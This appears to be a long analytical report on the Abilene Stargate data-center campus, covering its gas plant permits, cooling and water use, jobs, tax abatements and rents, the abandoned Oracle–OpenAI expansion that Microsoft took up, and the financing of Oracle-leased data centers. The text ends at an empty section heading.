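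The turbines would pollute far more in regular use than as backup. According to Floodlight, the permits for the turbines and generators cap greenhouse gases at more than 1.6 million tons a year and other harmful pollutants at about 1,000 tons. Running at full power all year, the turbines would generate about 3.2 million megawatt-hours. The greenhouse gas limit works out at half a ton per megawatt-hour, close to what turbines of this type emit, so it evidently allows for almost constant use. If the turbines ran for 200 hours a year, they would emit only about 36,000 tons of greenhouse gases.

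The site has permission for 62 diesel generators in addition to the gas plant, which Oracle presented as a cleaner alternative to "traditional, higher-emission diesel generators". The permit holder has also applied to run the five GE turbines on diesel for up to 200 hours a year each and on gas for the rest of the year. TCEQ's *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application* gives the application's proposed yearly emissions as 78 tons of nitrogen oxides and 44 tons of fine particles.

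TCEQ approved the turbines on 22 January 2025, the day after the White House announced Stargate. Crusoe used a "standard permit" for the turbines and a "permit by rule" for the diesel generators. Neither requires an environmental study, public notice or a comment period. Bruce Buckheit, a former head of air enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency, told Floodlight that states normally use permits by rule for "small things that happen a lot", such as gas stations. TCEQ responded that it issues only permits that comply with state and federal rules.

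Crusoe later applied for a major permit, which does require public comment, for 41 more turbines. These are probably for the neighboring buildings that now belong to Microsoft. Buckheit said splitting the applications could violate federal policy, which requires regulators to assess a project as a whole.

### How much the wind mattered

Lochmiller's main problem in early 2024 was finding a large grid connection, which Lancium already had. Crusoe said in May 2025 that "abundant, low-cost wind energy" had weighed heavily in its choice of Abilene. This is partly true, since West Texas often has a surplus of wind power.

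The price of electricity also matters less to an AI data center than to a bitcoin miner. At full load the campus would use about 10 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so a price one cent lower per kilowatt-hour would save about $100 million, while the chips cost Oracle roughly $3.6 billion a year by Epoch AI's figures. A bitcoin miner can switch off when the wind drops and the price rises, but Oracle has good reason to keep its chips working day and night. When the wind drops, other power plants, many of them gas-fired, have to supply the campus through the grid. Cheap wind power probably helped bring Crusoe to Abilene, but the available grid connection was probably the bigger reason.

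### Water

Oracle expects maintenance of the cooling system to use about 12,625 gallons of water per building each year, or 101,000 gallons for all eight buildings. One American household uses about as much. The figure excludes the water that employees use and the water that first filled the pipes, and Oracle did not say how much the pipes took.

The closed loop saves a great deal of water. Evaporating a liter of water removes about 0.7 kilowatt-hours of heat, so removing all the heat from 824 MW of computers this way would take about 2.8 billion gallons a year, as much as 28,000 households use. A real evaporative system would need less in cool weather or when the computers were not running at full capacity.

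Closed-loop cooling uses more electricity, about 190 MW more at peak than a more typical 20% overhead would require. Over a year, the extra could reach 1.7 billion kilowatt-hours, more than half of what the gas plant could generate. Epoch AI says builders of the Stargate sites chose closed loops to address public concern about water. It says closed loops and on-site gas plants probably save time but make the sites more expensive.

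### Construction jobs and permanent jobs

About 3,000 people were working on the site each day in May 2025, and Crusoe expected nearly 5,000 during the second phase. But Oracle counted more than 6,400 that September, and its representatives later put the number of construction jobs at 9,000 (Hunt, McAfee and Walden, 2026, *Officials say data centers can boost local economies*).

Far fewer people will work there permanently. The Development Corporation of Abilene, the local agency that recruits employers, expected at least 50 jobs per building, or 400 in all (*Project Radiance*, 2025). In August 2026, Oracle put the number at 1,000. Its earlier promise of nearly 1,700 included the expansion next door, which it has since given up.

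*The Economic and Fiscal Benefits of a Major Data Center Investment* (2025), by the Texas economics firm The Perryman Group, estimates a much larger total of 2,354 jobs. That total includes jobs supplying power to the campus and jobs at shops and other businesses where campus employees spend their wages. The development corporation supplied the construction costs and other basic data for the study. The corporation also has a stake in the result, since the study projected that it would receive $9.1 million in sales tax from the construction.

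Crusoe and Oracle both cite the corporation's estimate that the first two buildings will have an economic impact of about $1 billion over 20 years, or $50 million a year. "Economic impact" can mean several things. The Perryman Group projects that the two buildings will add $92 million a year to local output, or $1.8 billion over 20 years, and $52 million a year in property tax, or just over $1 billion. For all eight buildings, its property tax projection comes to $4.2 billion, and the corporation's estimate of economic impact is "$4 billion+". The corporation's two estimates may therefore be mostly property tax, about four fifths of which would go to the school district.

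### Tax forgone per job

A tax abatement is a local government's agreement not to tax part of a new project's value for some years. Abilene and Taylor County had granted none for over a decade before this project, according to the Texas Economic Development Council (2025). The city's abatement exempts 85% of the project's value. Urban Renewal Atlas' *Taylor County* gives the same percentage for the county and a term of ten years for both abatements.

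Texas law limits these tax abatements to ten years, according to Compute Law Blog. A city must also offer the same terms to other projects in the same zone, and school districts cannot grant these abatements. The development corporation described the 50 jobs per building as "anticipated", so they may not be a condition of the abatement.

The Perryman study makes it possible to estimate what the city and county gave up in taxes. Its tables of market and taxable values imply that the finished campus and its equipment are worth about $16.4 billion, and that the abatement is 85% for the city and 80% for the county. The county figure is probably more reliable than the Atlas's. If the city collects $18.6 million, or 15% of the full tax, the full tax is $124 million.

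| Per year | City of Abilene | Taylor County | Abilene school district |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of value exempt | 85% | 80% | None |
| Tax collected from the campus | $18.6 million | $18.0 million | $162.8 million |
| Tax forgone | $106 million | $72 million | None |

The city and county together forgo about $178 million a year in taxes. That is about $445,000 for each of the 400 permanent jobs the development corporation expected, or $178,000 for each of Oracle's 1,000. Even if every job in the Perryman study is counted, the figure is about $75,000 per job.

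Both the tax collected and the tax forgone depend on the appraised value, and would nearly double if appraisers used Epoch AI's $31.2 billion, though the value will fall as the chips age. The tax forgone is a loss only if Crusoe would have built in Abilene without an abatement. Otherwise, the city and county gave up nothing and gained $37 million a year.

Even after the abatement, the Development Corporation of Abilene estimates that the city will receive $22.6 million a year in property tax from the campus, equal to 32% of what the city had budgeted from that tax. The corporation uses the same amount for all 20 years, which may be too low for the second decade, because the owners will owe tax on the full value once a ten-year abatement ends, and Oracle will probably have installed newer chips by then.

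The school district is projected to receive the most tax from the campus, more than twice the $61.5 million it was due to collect from all property in 2024. However, Texas reduces its aid to school districts as their tax base grows, so the district will keep only part of the gain.

The state may have given up more tax revenue than the city and county. Texas exempts large data centers from its 6.25% sales tax on servers, cooling equipment and electricity, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *The San Angelo Data Center Will Qualify for a Huge Tax Incentive*. If Oracle's purchases for Abilene qualify, it would save about $1.3 billion on $21.4 billion of chips and other computing equipment, and would save more each time it replaced them.

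### Rents and local opinion

Average rent in Abilene was almost $2,600 a month in August 2026, nearly 50% more than a year earlier and higher than in Austin, according to Zillow figures reported by Hunt and colleagues. The city already had too little housing for its three universities and Air Force base. Thousands of construction workers then arrived, and some landlords switched to short-term rentals. One tenant said his landlord refused to renew his lease in order to rent the house on Airbnb for $7,000 a month. Abilene Christian University had more than 100 incoming students with nowhere to live and planned to reopen a residence hall it had intended to demolish.

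The Perryman study did not forecast the rise in rents. It counted higher home values as a benefit because they bring in more property tax. But a rent increase of nearly 50% adds about $10,000 a year for a household paying the average rent. If 3,000 households faced that increase, together they would pay about $30 million more a year, as much as Oracle says the city will gain from the project. Tenants with older leases may have had smaller increases, and rents could fall when the workers leave.

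Michael Prado, who finds housing for homeless families, said it now takes up to six months to place someone, up from just over a month. He is also getting calls from data center workers with nowhere to stay. He said he doesn't hate the data center, and he doesn't blame city officials or feel sure that the data center caused the housing shortage.

People living beside the site are angrier. Omaira Garcia, whose house is about 500 yards from the gas plant, told Floodlight that she learned about the data center only after construction began, and that she later put the house up for sale but received no offers. Lexi Smith, who lives across the street from the site, complained to Hunt and colleagues about traffic, damaged roads and worse air and water, and said no amount of money would make up for it.

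Misty Mayo, who runs the development corporation, said in a promotional video that the new revenue pays for roads and that the workers keep local stores full. Crusoe told Floodlight that its investments are funding fire trucks, school expansions and road improvements. Downtown, an employee at a brewery had noticed many customers from the data center, but employees at the theater, a coffee shop and a delicatessen had seen no increase.

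Opposition has also grown elsewhere in Texas. The state introduced a moratorium on data center approvals in 2026, when nearly $90 billion of projects were already under construction, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion in Active Data Center*. Governor Greg Abbott once called the industry the state's "gold rush", but Floodlight reports that he has become less enthusiastic amid widespread opposition.

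## September 2025 to June 2026: the expansion that Oracle and OpenAI gave up

While Crusoe was putting up the eight buildings, Oracle and OpenAI were negotiating for more space next door. They gave up in early 2026, before Oracle had signed a lease for the expansion, and Microsoft took the site instead. OpenAI did not cancel any of the existing campus, although some of the coverage made it sound that way. The eight buildings already had a tenant and construction loans.

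The talks began in mid-2025, soon after the $11.6 billion financing. In September, OpenAI announced several new Stargate sites and a "potential expansion of 600 megawatts" near the Abilene campus. Fortune (2025) described it as an expansion "on another site" in the city.

### How 600, 800 and 900 MW fit together

Reports give at least four figures for the extra capacity. Most of the disagreement comes from mixing IT power with facility power. The rest comes from confusing the plan that Oracle and OpenAI dropped with the slightly larger one that Microsoft took up.

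Crusoe (2026) gives the clearest figures in its announcement of the Microsoft campus, which will have two buildings with 336 MW of IT power each, or 672 MW in total, on a 900 MW site. Facility power is therefore about 1.34 times IT power. At that ratio, 600 MW of IT power would need about 800 MW of facility power, which is both the size PFI gave for the abandoned expansion and the difference between the existing 1.2 GW and the 2.0 GW under discussion.

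| Figure | Whose plan | What it probably measures |
|---|---|---|
| 600 MW | Oracle and OpenAI | IT power |
| 800 MW | Oracle and OpenAI | Facility power |
| 700 MW | Microsoft | IT power, rounded up from 672 MW |
| 900 MW | Microsoft | Facility power, and the capacity of the site's own power plant |

OpenAI did not say what kind of power its 600 MW figure referred to, so the match is an inference. Epoch AI writes that OpenAI had planned to expand the site to 2.1 GW, but that total probably comes from adding Microsoft's 900 MW to the original 1.2 GW.

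### How the talks ended

Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) reported the collapse of the negotiations on 6 March 2026. Its unnamed sources said that the talks had dragged on over financing and OpenAI's frequently changing forecasts of its computing needs. The full article, reprinted by Insurance Journal (2026), added that relations between Oracle and Crusoe had become strained. Earlier in the year, winter weather had disrupted some of the liquid-cooling equipment, and buildings had gone offline for days. Only two buildings were operating at the time, so the failure could have shut down all the working capacity on the campus.

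Both companies said their relationship was strong. On 9 March Oracle called reports about Abilene "false and incorrect", according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed*. Oracle said it had finished leasing sites for the 4.5 GW it had agreed to develop for OpenAI. The next day it denied that the planned capacity at Abilene was delayed. None of these statements contradicted the main claim that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped a lease they had been discussing. Shareholders were suing Oracle over what it had disclosed about its data centers, so it had a reason to respond to any suggestion of trouble.

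OpenAI confirmed the decision but presented it as a choice between sites. Sachin Katti, its head of compute infrastructure, wrote that OpenAI had considered expanding Abilene but "ultimately chose to put that additional capacity in other locations". He said the company had more than half a dozen sites under development, including one with Oracle in Wisconsin (O'Brien, 2026, *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want*).

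### Meta, Nvidia and then Microsoft

Crusoe now had no tenant for the expansion site. Meta began to consider leasing it, with help from Nvidia. According to Insurance Journal, Nvidia paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit because it wanted the new buildings to hold its own chips rather than those of its rival AMD. Nvidia had some reason to worry, since Meta had agreed in February to install 6 GW of AMD equipment.

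The $150 million deposit was small compared with the sales at stake. By Epoch AI's standard costs, servers and networking for 600 MW of IT power would cost about $15.6 billion. The deposit was about 1% of that, though Nvidia would not receive the full $15.6 billion.

Meta did not take the site. Microsoft had agreed to lease about 700 MW there by 24 March, according to a Reuters report carried by WIXX, and Crusoe announced the new campus three days later. But Meta did sign with Crusoe in June 2026 for about 1.6 GW at two other sites, in Childress, Texas, and Warrenton, Missouri, according to *Meta signs new AI computing deals with data-centre firm Crusoe* (Stan, 2026).

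Each of the two buildings on Microsoft's campus will have more than three times the IT power of one of OpenAI's buildings next door. The 900 MW power plant, which Crusoe will pair with batteries, is large enough to run the entire campus, unlike the gas plant at OpenAI's site. Crusoe expects to supply power to the first Microsoft building in mid-2027. Epoch AI projects that the campus will be complete in the last quarter of that year and estimates its cost, including chips, at $25.5 billion.

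Microsoft was an unlikely neighbor because it had let Oracle take on some of OpenAI's expansion in 2024 and was now taking space that OpenAI had turned down. It still owned about 27% of OpenAI, but O'Brien notes that by then the two companies were increasingly developing AI separately.

Plans for the eight funded buildings did not change. A person familiar with the situation told Reuters that OpenAI's existing agreements with Oracle were the same as before. Crusoe kept building the remaining six, but in March it gave the end of 2026 as their completion date, later than the mid-2026 date Oracle had been defending.

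### What lenders objected to

In April 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* explained the financing trouble more specifically. According to the summary in Benzinga's *Why Oracle's AI Spending Spree Has Wall Street On Edge*, some lenders avoided projects where Oracle would be the tenant, which pushed developers such as Crusoe toward Microsoft. Banks had already lent so much against Oracle's leases that they were reaching their limits on lending tied to a single company.

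The earlier Abilene financing gives an idea of how much more they would have had to lend. If the expansion had cost the same per MW of IT power as the last six buildings, and the owners had borrowed the same share, the sums would have been roughly these:

| | Eight funded buildings | 600 MW expansion (estimate) | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of buildings | $15.0 billion | $11.3 billion | $26.3 billion |
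| Construction loans | $9.4 billion | $6.9 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Equity | $5.6 billion | $4.4 billion | $10.0 billion |

Lenders would have had more than $16 billion at stake in one place, all of it to be repaid from Oracle's rent. A second set of buildings next door would not have spread their risk, because if Oracle had stopped paying, the lenders would have had to find tenants for both sites at once.

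The owners would also have needed another $4.4 billion of equity. Blue Owl had put about $3 billion into the first eight buildings, according to *Oracle's $10bn Michigan data centre in limbo*, a *Financial Times* article reposted by juliachencoding (2025). That is a little over half of the joint venture's estimated equity, consistent with the newspaper's description of Blue Owl as the majority owner. The article also reported that Blue Owl's talks about funding an Oracle site in Michigan had stalled. Crusoe therefore could not assume that its largest partner would fund an expansion in Abilene.

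A higher interest rate alone would probably not have stopped the project. One extra percentage point on a $6.9 billion loan is $69 million a year. The chips for the same buildings would cost Oracle about $2.6 billion a year over six years, so even a much more expensive loan would have added only a few percent to the cost of the computing. If financing ended the talks, it was more likely because Crusoe could not find enough lenders willing to lend more against Oracle's rent at all.

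### Why Microsoft's lease was easier to finance

The land, the developer and the type of building were much the same for Microsoft as they would have been for Oracle. But lenders look first at who will owe the rent, and that had changed from Oracle to Microsoft.

The technology investor Tunguz lists Microsoft's credit rating as AAA, the highest possible, and Oracle's as BBB with a negative outlook, eight notches lower. Oracle had about $100 billion of debt, five times its shareholders' equity, while Microsoft had $80 billion, less than a quarter of its equity. A loan backed by Microsoft's rent could therefore appeal to cautious investors who would have refused one backed by Oracle's.

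Banks limit how much they lend to a single company, so a bank that was confident in Oracle's credit might still have had to turn the expansion down because it already held too many loans that depended on Oracle. The same bank could have had plenty of room for loans that depended on Microsoft.

With Microsoft as the tenant, the rent also no longer depends on payments from OpenAI. Microsoft can pay it from its other businesses even if its investment in OpenAI becomes worthless.

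But the Microsoft deal is an imperfect test of what lenders would accept. Crusoe did not name any lenders when it announced the campus, and reports differ on what Microsoft agreed to. Reuters described a lease, as did ServerNews' *Crusoe набрала контрактов почти на 5 ГВт ИИ ЦОД* (2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg story, but Epoch AI writes that Microsoft acquired the site. If Microsoft bought the site and is paying for construction itself, Crusoe may not have needed a large loan, which would also have avoided the lenders' objections to Oracle.

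### Whether OpenAI's needs had changed

OpenAI's explanation has good support. Its September 2025 list of new sites with Oracle included just one in the Midwest. By April 2026 there were two, in Port Washington, Wisconsin, and Saline Township, Michigan. Epoch AI expected them to have 1.3 GW and 1.4 GW of facility power respectively, each much more than the 800 MW expansion at Abilene. Work on both had begun by March 2026, so OpenAI had somewhere else to put the capacity before the public learned that the talks had failed.

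Oracle also financed at least one of those sites, the Michigan campus. It raised $16.3 billion after US banks retreated and the bond investor PIMCO took about $10 billion of the debt, according to The Next Web's *Oracle needed the world’s biggest bond fund*. So Oracle could still finance a new site larger than the Abilene expansion if a big enough investor outside the banks took most of the debt.

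The Information reported another reason, which Tom's Hardware found persuasive. Power for the expansion was about a year away, and by then Nvidia would be selling its Vera Rubin chips, which are much more efficient than the Blackwell chips in the first eight buildings. So OpenAI would have been paying for outdated hardware before the new buildings opened.

This is a weak argument, because Oracle buys most of its equipment late in construction and could have filled the new buildings with Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects Microsoft to do something similar. It projects that Microsoft's campus will have the equivalent of 1.48 million H100s, compared with about 1.02 million at OpenAI's campus, even though OpenAI's has more IT power. A year's wait for electricity is also not long compared with the alternatives. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's large sites in Wisconsin and Michigan to be finished at the end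 of 2028, a year after Microsoft's campus.

The winter outage is not a convincing explanation either. It may have made Oracle less eager to sign another lease with Crusoe, but within weeks Microsoft chose Crusoe for buildings that also use closed-loop liquid cooling.

PFI saw a sharp change in lenders' attitudes, because Lancium had easily raised $600 million for the first 1.2 GW at Abilene in October 2025, but months later financing became a problem at "the very same site". However, the $600 million consisted of a $350 million loan and a $250 million letter of credit (a bank's promise to pay if Lancium doesn't), and it supported a campus that already had a tenant. The expansion needed about $7 billion of loans, which was much harder to raise, so the comparison does not prove that lenders had turned against Abilene.

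The two main explanations are compatible. Lenders' reluctance probably made the expansion slow and uncertain, and the new sites in the Midwest allowed OpenAI to give it up. OpenAI's changing forecasts would have made financing even harder, because a developer can't arrange a loan until it knows how much space the tenant will lease. Crusoe found Microsoft quickly, which is the best evidence that Abilene itself was not the problem. The companies have not disclosed whether any lender offered to finance the expansion with Oracle as tenant, or on what terms, so it is impossible to tell whether OpenAI would have stayed if the money had been available.

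### Crusoe's Wyoming site

Crusoe had a similar problem near Cheyenne, Wyoming, where it was planning a 1.8 GW campus with the energy company Tallgrass. According to ServerNews, Crusoe said on 9 June 2026 that it had paused construction at the request of an unnamed customer. Collins (2026), in *Crusoe claimed it “paused” a plan to build a Wyoming data center*, reported instead that Crusoe had failed to win customers, including Google.

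Crusoe announced on 6 November that Google had bought the site. Google evidently wanted the location but may not have wanted Crusoe as its landlord. Crusoe had chosen the land, obtained government approvals and planned a power supply that combined the grid, gas turbines and fuel cells. It described the sale as the completion of its work before construction and mentioned no further role in the project.

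Crusoe did better at Abilene than in Wyoming because it kept the job of developing the new campus. In Wyoming it was paid for preparing the site but apparently gave up the larger business of building and running the data center. Crusoe had enough other work to withstand the loss, as its data center contracts grew from 4.9 GW in June to more than 6 GW by November, after the sale to Google.

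## September 2025 to December 2026: how lenders and investors treated Oracle-leased projects

Within six months of the $11.6 billion financing, banks had arranged about $56 billion of loans for three more campuses that Oracle would lease and OpenAI would use. That is about six times the $9.4 billion borrowed at Abilene. As at Abilene, the owner of the buildings at each campus borrows against Oracle's rent. By 2026 many lenders held as much debt that depended on Oracle as they wanted.

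### $56 billion for Texas, Wisconsin and New Mexico

By early September 2025, JPMorgan and the Japanese bank MUFG were leading a debt package of roughly $38 billion for two data center campuses, according to Bloomberg's *Banks Ready $38 Billion of Debt for Oracle-Tied Data Centers* (2025). The package consisted of a $23.25 billion loan for a campus in Shackelford County, Texas, near Abilene, and $14.75 billion for one in Wisconsin. Vantage Data Centers is developing both.

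Amodeo gives the expected terms in *Record US$38b debt sale nears for Oracle-tied data centres*. The loans would run for four years, and the borrower could extend them twice, by a year each time. Interest would be about 2.5 percentage points above a benchmark market rate that moves with central bank rates. Vantage would pay only interest during construction and start repaying principal once the data centers are operating. The Abilene partners never disclosed the terms of their own loans, but JPMorgan led those too, so the terms may be similar.

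Project Jupiter, a campus in New Mexico, received a loan of about $18 billion on 7 November 2025. About 20 banks took part, led by SMBC, BNP Paribas, Goldman Sachs and MUFG, according to Bloomberg's *Banks Lend $18 Billion for Oracle-Tied Data Center in New Mexico* (2025). Blue Owl owns the developer, Stack Infrastructure.

Lenders were eager to fund data centers that autumn. When bonds for Meta's Hyperion campus began trading in October, their price rose as much as 10 cents on the dollar, giving the bond investor PIMCO a paper profit of about $2 billion. A banker quoted in Octus' *Banks Prep Series of Multibillion-Dollar Debt Offerings for Oracle* called Oracle a strong tenant.

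The table compares these projects with Abilene and the Michigan campus, which was financed in the first half of 2026. The power figures are approximate.

| | Abilene | Texas and Wisconsin | New Mexico | Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Crusoe | Vantage | Stack | Related Digital |
| Debt | $9.4 billion | $38 billion | $18 billion | $14 billion |
| Type of debt | Construction loans | Four-year loans | Project loan | 19.5-year bonds |
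| Known equity | $5.6 billion | Not disclosed | $3 billion | $2 billion |
| Equity investors | Blue Owl, Crusoe, Primary | Not disclosed | Blue Owl | Related Digital, Blackstone |
| Loan-to-cost | 63% | Not known | about 86% | about 86% |
| Facility power | 1.2 GW | 3.3 GW | 2.45 GW | 1.4 GW |
| Debt per GW | $7.8 billion | $11.5 billion | $7.3 billion | $10.0 billion |

The 86% for New Mexico is correct only if Blue Owl's stake is all the equity. If so, the lenders there would lose principal once the campus lost more than about 14% of its value, compared with 37% at Abilene. For Texas and Wisconsin, the debt per GW is nearly as much as the $12.9 billion total cost per GW of the last six Abilene buildings. Either those campuses are more expensive to build or their owners also borrowed a larger share of the cost.

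By November 2025, OpenAI's partners had taken on or were still negotiating $96 billion in debt, according to the *Financial Times*. *OpenAI's partners are carrying $96 billion in debt* (Edwards, 2025) attributes $28 billion of this to Blue Owl and Crusoe, which matches the newspaper's figure of about $10 billion for Abilene plus the $18 billion for New Mexico.

### What lenders got in return for the thinner cushion

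The New Mexico lease helps explain why banks accepted so little equity. A person quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays* (2026) said Oracle can't terminate the lease under any circumstances and is responsible for the cost of the debt. Those terms make the loan closer to a loan to Oracle, so the value of the buildings matters less.

Those protections were tested in September 2026, when Oracle sent Blue Owl's developer a notice of force majeure, a clause that excuses a company from an obligation because of events outside its control. Oracle has to secure power for the campus, which is meant to run on gas-powered fuel cells, and it warned of possible delays.

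The notice doesn't release Oracle from the lease. It lets Oracle pay a lower, development-stage rent for longer if the campus misses its 2028 opening. Blue Owl earns 9% a year on its equity during development and expects about 11% afterwards, so on $3 billion a year's delay would postpone roughly $60 million of income. Blue Owl would still receive the higher rent for the full planned term, only later. (Oracle has said that it pays nothing on its data center leases until it receives the finished buildings, so New Mexico appears to be an exception.)

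Both companies said the notice changed little. Oracle said the project was on schedule, but its shares fell about 4%. The analyst Jackson Ader said delays of this kind might spread and would hurt Oracle more than its richer competitors (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*).

### Blue Owl stays out of Michigan

Blue Owl had provided equity at Abilene and in New Mexico, so investors noticed in December 2025 when it put none into Oracle's campus in Saline Township, Michigan. The *Financial Times* reported that Blue Owl's talks had stalled and called the project "in limbo". Oracle confirmed that Blue Owl would not invest. According to Bloomberg's *Oracle-Blue Owl Decoupling Rattles Markets Ahead of Debt Deluge* (2025), the financing was otherwise going largely as expected, but Oracle's shares fell again.

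The Michigan project did get financing, so Oracle was right that it could go ahead without Blue Owl. Related Digital and the investment firm Blackstone supplied about $2 billion of equity, and the owners sold about $14 billion of bonds, of which PIMCO bought around $10 billion.

The borrowing was expensive, though, at 7.5% a year for 19.5 years. The bonds pay only interest for the first six years, and the principal is repaid over the next 13. The Next Web notes that the total interest will exceed the amount borrowed. With equal annual payments during those 13 years, the interest comes to about $14.7 billion on $14 billion of bonds. TD Cowen, an investment bank, reported that US banks had been pulling back from Oracle's data centers because they doubted that AI demand would last at the scale Oracle projected.

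### How an exposure limit works

A bank's limit on lending to one company also covers loans that depend on that company indirectly. The borrowers in Abilene, Wisconsin and New Mexico are separate companies, but Oracle pays rent to all of them, so a cautious bank counts their loans together toward its limit for Oracle.

Suppose a bank sets a limit of $6 billion for Oracle and then helps to arrange the Texas and Wisconsin loans:

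| Lending that depends on Oracle | Plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Loans to Oracle itself | $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Share of the Abilene loans | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Share of the New Mexico loan | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| New commitment for Texas and Wisconsin | $5.0 billion | $5.0 billion |
| Less the part sold to other lenders | −$4.0 billion | −$2.0 billion |
| Total | $5.0 billion | $7.0 billion |

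The bank expected to finish $1 billion below its limit, but it could sell only half of what it planned, so it is $1 billion above. It can't lend against another Oracle lease, even on very good terms, but it could lend up to $6 billion against Microsoft leases, assuming it has the same limit for Microsoft and no existing loans against Microsoft leases. This difference helps explain what happened to the Abilene expansion.

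The bank in this example could get back under its limit by selling another $1 billion of the loan at a discount. At 98 cents on the dollar, it would lose $20 million. At a margin of 2.5 percentage points, the bank would have earned about $25 million a year on that part of the loan, so the loss equals nearly ten months of margin.

The bank's other option is a significant risk transfer, in which it keeps the loan but pays credit funds or insurers to cover part of the loss if the borrower defaults. For example, investors might agree to cover the first $150 million of losses on $1 billion of loans in return for a yearly fee.

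### JPMorgan's slow sale of the $38 billion

JPMorgan and MUFG spent months trying to spread the $38 billion among more lenders, and some banks reportedly offered their portions of the debt at a discount to buyers outside the banking industry, according to a *Financial Times* report summarized in The Decoder's *Building AI data centers is becoming a stress test for banks*. JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley and SMBC were looking for ways to pass on the risk of data center loans. Matthew Moniot of the investment firm Man Group said the sums were so large that banks quickly start "choking".

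Risk transfers are harder to arrange for data centers than for most loans. Frank Benhamou of Cheyne Capital, a credit investor, considers data center transfers riskier than usual because there are only a few operators, and construction can fail or go far over budget. Investors can price a transfer that covers hundreds of small business loans because a few of the loans will probably default every year. If a transfer covers only a handful of loans that all depend on Oracle, investors may lose nothing for years and then lose their whole investment at once.

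Banks also bought credit default swaps on Oracle, which work like insurance on the company's debt. In November 2025, five-year protection cost about 1.04% a year, or $104,000 a year to insure $10 million of debt, more than double the price in late September. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Races to Cut Its Risk From AI's Borrowing Binge* (2025) reported that by 5 December the price had reached its highest level since the 2008 financial crisis. The price can rise because investors are more worried about default, but it also rises when banks with large Oracle loans all want insurance at the same time.

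In Business Insider's *Oracle and OpenAI's data center buildout requires billions in debt*, a person familiar with the loans said that both projects were fully financed and that the syndication had been successful overall. The person said interest had slowed only at the end of a very large offering, which had not alarmed the bankers, but acknowledged that banks and other investors had become wary of lending too much against Oracle.

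These accounts are compatible because once the arranging banks have committed to a loan, the developer can draw on it whether or not the banks manage to sell it on. Slow sales therefore did not stop construction in Texas or Wisconsin, but they made it harder for the same banks to lend to the next Oracle project, which is why bond investors such as PIMCO became so important.

### Oracle's rating and its last $20 billion

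Oracle's finances were weakening as its landlords borrowed. S&P estimated that Oracle's yearly cash shortfall, already nearly $24 billion, could widen to $42 billion (Stanciuc, 2026, *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade*). On 9 July S&P cut the company's rating from BBB to BBB- with a stable outlook, meaning it did not expect to cut the rating again soon.

Some critics thought S&P's rating of Oracle was too high. Koharki (2026) argued in *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call* that Oracle's figures did not justify even BBB-. Another downgrade would also affect Oracle's landlords, because a tenant's rating limits the rating of debt backed by its rent. S&P could then rate bonds backed by the Abilene lease as junk even if Oracle had never missed a payment.

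In February 2026, Oracle announced a plan to close the gap by raising $45 billion to $50 billion during the year, as Axios' *Oracle to raise $50 billion as AI debt piles up* (2026) reported. In April, Morgan Stanley's analysts estimated that Oracle would need more than $100 billion on top of that through 2027 and early 2028, according to Benzinga.

On 28 October Oracle set itself a much lower ceiling. It promised to raise no more than $20 billion of new money from the capital markets through its 2030 fiscal year, apart from refinancing old debt. It priced the whole amount on 2 November, half in shares and half in bonds. EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes* (2026) gives the terms:

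- Oracle sold the shares at $116, 11% below the previous Friday's closing price and about half of what they had traded at a year earlier.
- The bonds pay between 7% for those due in 2029 and 8.65% for those due in 2046. The average, weighted by amount, is about 7.8%.

A year earlier, Oracle's bonds due in 2030 were yielding 4.62%. Its new bonds due in 2031 pay 7.45%. General changes in interest rates may explain some of the difference, but an increase of nearly three percentage points in a year is very large for a company that is still investment grade.

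### Oracle's claim to be "fully funded"

On 20 November Oracle announced that it had secured all the money it needed to fulfill its contract with OpenAI. It said its financing from vendors was in place and that any further talks with vendors were "just additional options". It also dismissed in advance any contrary media reports, without naming any. The statement came out a minute after US markets closed, and Oracle's shares rose as much as 3.3% in after-hours trading, according to Dina (2026), in *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*.

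The statement is plausible, but it depends on other companies' money. In vendor financing, suppliers let Oracle pay later or lend it the price of their equipment. Oracle also counts on customers to pay in advance or bring their own chips. These arrangements probably explain most of the difference between Morgan Stanley's $100 billion figure and Oracle's $20 billion ceiling. The ceiling covers only what Oracle itself raises, so it would not stop developers from borrowing more against Oracle's leases.

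There are signs that the plan is working. Oracle's capital spending in the quarter to August 2026 was $28.5 billion, but its free cash flow (the cash left after that spending) was only $5 billion below zero. Its operations must therefore have brought in about $23.5 billion in three months, compared with $32 billion in the whole previous year. Much of the increase probably came from customers' advance payments, which Oracle has already spent and for which it must still deliver computing power.

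Oracle expects capital spending to peak in this fiscal year and the next, BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle plans to raise US$20B through bonds and stock sales* (2026) reported. The company forecasts positive free cash flow from the second half of fiscal 2028, which begins in December 2027, and more than $30 billion in fiscal 2029. Those forecasts assume that OpenAI pays. Being fully funded means Oracle has the money to build what OpenAI ordered, but it does not show whether OpenAI can afford it.

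### OpenAI's revenue and losses

In late 2025, OpenAI expected about $20 billion in revenue for that year. By the end of November 2026, its annualized revenue was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting summarized in Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026).

In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). At that rate it would lose nearly $44 billion a year, and the $122 billion it raised in March 2026 would cover less than three years.

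OpenAI's largest payments to Oracle, reported to average $60 billion a year, start in 2027. OpenAI would have to more than double its revenue or keep finding new investors to cover these payments and its other costs. HSBC calculated in 2025 that OpenAI would need another $207 billion of funding even if its revenue passed $200 billion by 2030.

### Why Crusoe's value tripled

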